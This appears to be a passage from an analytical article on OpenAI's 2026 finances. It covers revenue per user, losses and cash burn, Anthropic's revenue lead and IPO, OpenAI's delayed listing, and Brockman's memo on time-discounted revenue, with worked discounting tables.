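Revenue per user rose by a little more than half. If it had stayed at $27, the 300 million new users would have raised annualised revenue by $8 billion, to $32 billion. The other $18 billion of the increase came from higher revenue per user.

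That is the kind of result Simo wanted, but her instruction can't account for all of it. The total includes what software developers pay for the API, and a company can spend millions there even if none of its employees open ChatGPT. It also includes advertising, which OpenAI says is growing quickly, so someone who chats more about recipes and sees more ads raises the average without becoming more productive.

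The $500 plan and the Premium seats for businesses let OpenAI charge its heaviest users more. But in the summer the company cut the prices of its two newest models, as businesses became more careful about spending on AI and moved some work to cheaper Chinese systems, according to CBINEWS. After the cuts, OpenAI's revenue from those models would fall unless customers used more tokens.

Demand was also rising across the industry. Anthropic more than doubled its revenue in the second quarter, so a company selling coding agents in 2026 could grow very fast without Simo's speech. OpenAI's sales to businesses would probably have grown that year even if it had kept Sora and never mentioned side quests. The best evidence that Simo deserves some credit is that growth picked up in the quarter when ChatGPT Work arrived, but the new models released with it may have caused the increase.

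Forty-two dollars a year per user is $3.50 a month, including everything companies pay. OpenAI's forecast for 2030 requires about $13 a month from each of 900 million users, counting only what consumers pay.

### Losses grew as well

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $1.63 |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $1.84 |
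| Third | About $10 billion | $13.5 billion | About $1.35 |

The figures for the first two losses come from CBINEWS, and the figure for the third comes from Landymore. OpenAI lost more money every quarter, but in the third its revenue grew faster than its losses. This was the first sign in 2026 that growth might eventually make the company profitable. Sales were then flat for two months.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report by The Information that Forlini cites. That is more than five times the $8 billion it burned in 2025. For every dollar of revenue, it burned 61 cents last year and would burn about $1.29 this year. Cash burn differs from operating loss because paying employees in shares adds to the loss without using cash, while a payment for a data centre uses cash long before it appears in full as a cost.

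None of the published figures separates the cost of running ChatGPT from the cost of training new models and building data centres, so it would be wrong to blame the $45 billion on high-compute users.

A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last almost three years at this year's rate. But the company forecasts $105 billion of revenue for 2027, three times this year's, and it would take in less than half of that if sales stayed at the November level.

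### Anthropic moves ahead

In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time and Anthropic made a small operating profit, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion. Epoch AI's trend lines had suggested that Anthropic would catch up around August, a little later than it did.

In April, Dresser claimed that Anthropic's accounting had inflated its $30 billion total by about $8 billion. If its second-quarter revenue was inflated by the same proportion, the adjusted figure would be about $8.5 billion, still ahead of OpenAI's. OpenAI dismissed Dresser in August, after less than a year as chief revenue officer.

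The comparison of profits is less reliable. OpenAI's loss includes employees' share-based pay, which Anthropic has previously left out of the adjusted profit it reported to investors. It is unclear whether Anthropic did so again. If it did, counting that pay might turn its small profit into a loss, but one far smaller than OpenAI's $12.3 billion.

In November Anthropic went public, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in what Landymore calls the biggest IPO of all time. In early December its shares were trading 45 per cent above the IPO price.

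### How the IPO slipped to 2027

In March, OpenAI was reportedly aiming to list in the fourth quarter of 2026. Friar doubted whether the company could be ready, because it still had to set up compliance systems and improve its internal processes, according to Republic World's *OpenAI IPO Plans Hit Internal Friction as CFO Sarah Friar Flags Risks*. Altman was reportedly willing to move faster.

PitchBook's analysts agreed with Friar. In the second quarter, they called mid- to late 2027 "the more realistic window" for OpenAI's IPO and thought Anthropic was further along in its preparations. They warned that investors would judge the others against whichever company listed first. Anthropic's finances were healthier, so OpenAI had more to lose by listing second.

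OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed for an IPO, a week after Anthropic (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*). The Miami Herald dates the filing to late May. A confidential filing lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission review a company's draft prospectus before the public sees it, and does not commit the company to a listing date. OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a listing that could have come as early as the autumn, but it said "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

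Altman explained what he meant by this in a message to staff later that month, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He expected an IPO "within the next year". He wrote that progress on self-improving AI might change the world in surprising ways, and that there might be good reasons to stay private while that happened. The need for money to build computing infrastructure might also speed up the IPO. He announced that employees could sell shares at $687.69 each, so they would not have to wait for the IPO to get cash.

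The Decoder thought the real reason was that Anthropic was growing faster, OpenAI was still burning cash, and an early listing could lower its valuation. This explanation fits later events better than Altman's does. In August, Friar told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). She tied the date to the business rather than to self-improving AI.

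Friar also told staff that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility, and that they should not worry if Anthropic went public first. "We are running our own race," she said. The $122 billion was evidently the final size of the round announced in February at $110 billion. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

By December OpenAI was struggling to raise another $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had earlier discussed raising $30 billion, according to Faisal. The new valuation was 25 times annualised revenue, down from about 34 times in March. Investors hesitated even at this lower multiple, perhaps because revenue had stopped growing and they could now buy shares in Anthropic instead.

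Friar's claim about flexibility is believable because OpenAI has enough cash to wait through most of 2027 without an IPO. But waiting is risky because, as PitchBook warned, investors will compare OpenAI's results with those of a listed competitor that reports every quarter. If OpenAI's sales remain flat, the delay could lower its IPO price instead of raising it as intended.

### Brockman's memo of 3 December

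Brockman sent his memo on the same Thursday that the Journal reported the stalled revenue. The article appeared that evening, so the memo was probably not a reply to it, but he must have known the figures. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main measure. Staff were to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. Faisal quotes him as calling weekly users a "proxy metric", since gaining a user "requires a second step to turn into revenue".

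Time-discounted revenue is the value today of money that a company expects to receive later, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report. A company picks a yearly discount rate and divides the expected revenue by (1 + rate) once for each year it has to wait. Suppose OpenAI must choose between a small feature that will soon bring in $100 million and a larger product that will bring in $140 million later:

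| Project | Revenue | When it arrives | Value today at 10% a year | Value today at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feature | $100 million | In six months | $95 million | $88 million |
| Larger product | $140 million | In two years | $116 million | $83 million |

The larger product is the better choice at a rate of 10 per cent, but the small feature is better at 30 per cent. The published parts of the memo don't give a rate, but Brockman clearly had a high one in mind. He wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should have a horizon of about six months. He made exceptions for long-term work such as using AI to develop drugs, and for OpenAI's general reasoning models, which he expected to be the most important source of revenue over the next two years.

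The measure's weakness is that it counts revenue and ignores costs. A product that brings in $100 million and costs $150 million to run scores as well as one with the same revenue that costs $10 million. Brockman partly addressed this by asking for efficiency, arguing that if OpenAI needs less compute for each task, it can use more of its compute to earn money.

Simo and Brockman both wanted OpenAI to concentrate on fewer things, and both were thinking of business customers. But Simo wanted people to use more compute, while Brockman wanted each unit of compute to bring in more money. These aims are nearly the same for business customers that pay by the token, but they conflict for free accounts. A free user who starts giving ChatGPT long tasks uses more compute, as Simo wanted, but is mostly an expense by Brockman's standard.

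By his reasoning, "high-compute user" is a proxy too, because heavy use needs a second step to become revenue. Simo's quoted remarks left out that step, but Brockman made it the test for every project.

Brockman also gave staff a clearer rule than Simo had. In March, employees had to wait for Altman and Chen to decide which projects were distractions. With Brockman's measure, a team could at least estimate whether its own project was one, although OpenAI would still make exceptions for work it considered important, such as drug development.

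Brockman reaffirmed OpenAI's commitment to free and low-cost plans, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Tells Employees to Embrace Wall Street Pressure Ahead of 2027 IPO* (2026). A person familiar with the company's plans told Bloomberg that it still intended to grow beyond its 1.2 billion weekly users. Advertising gives OpenAI a financial reason to do so, because even a user who never subscribes can bring in some revenue within Brockman's six months.
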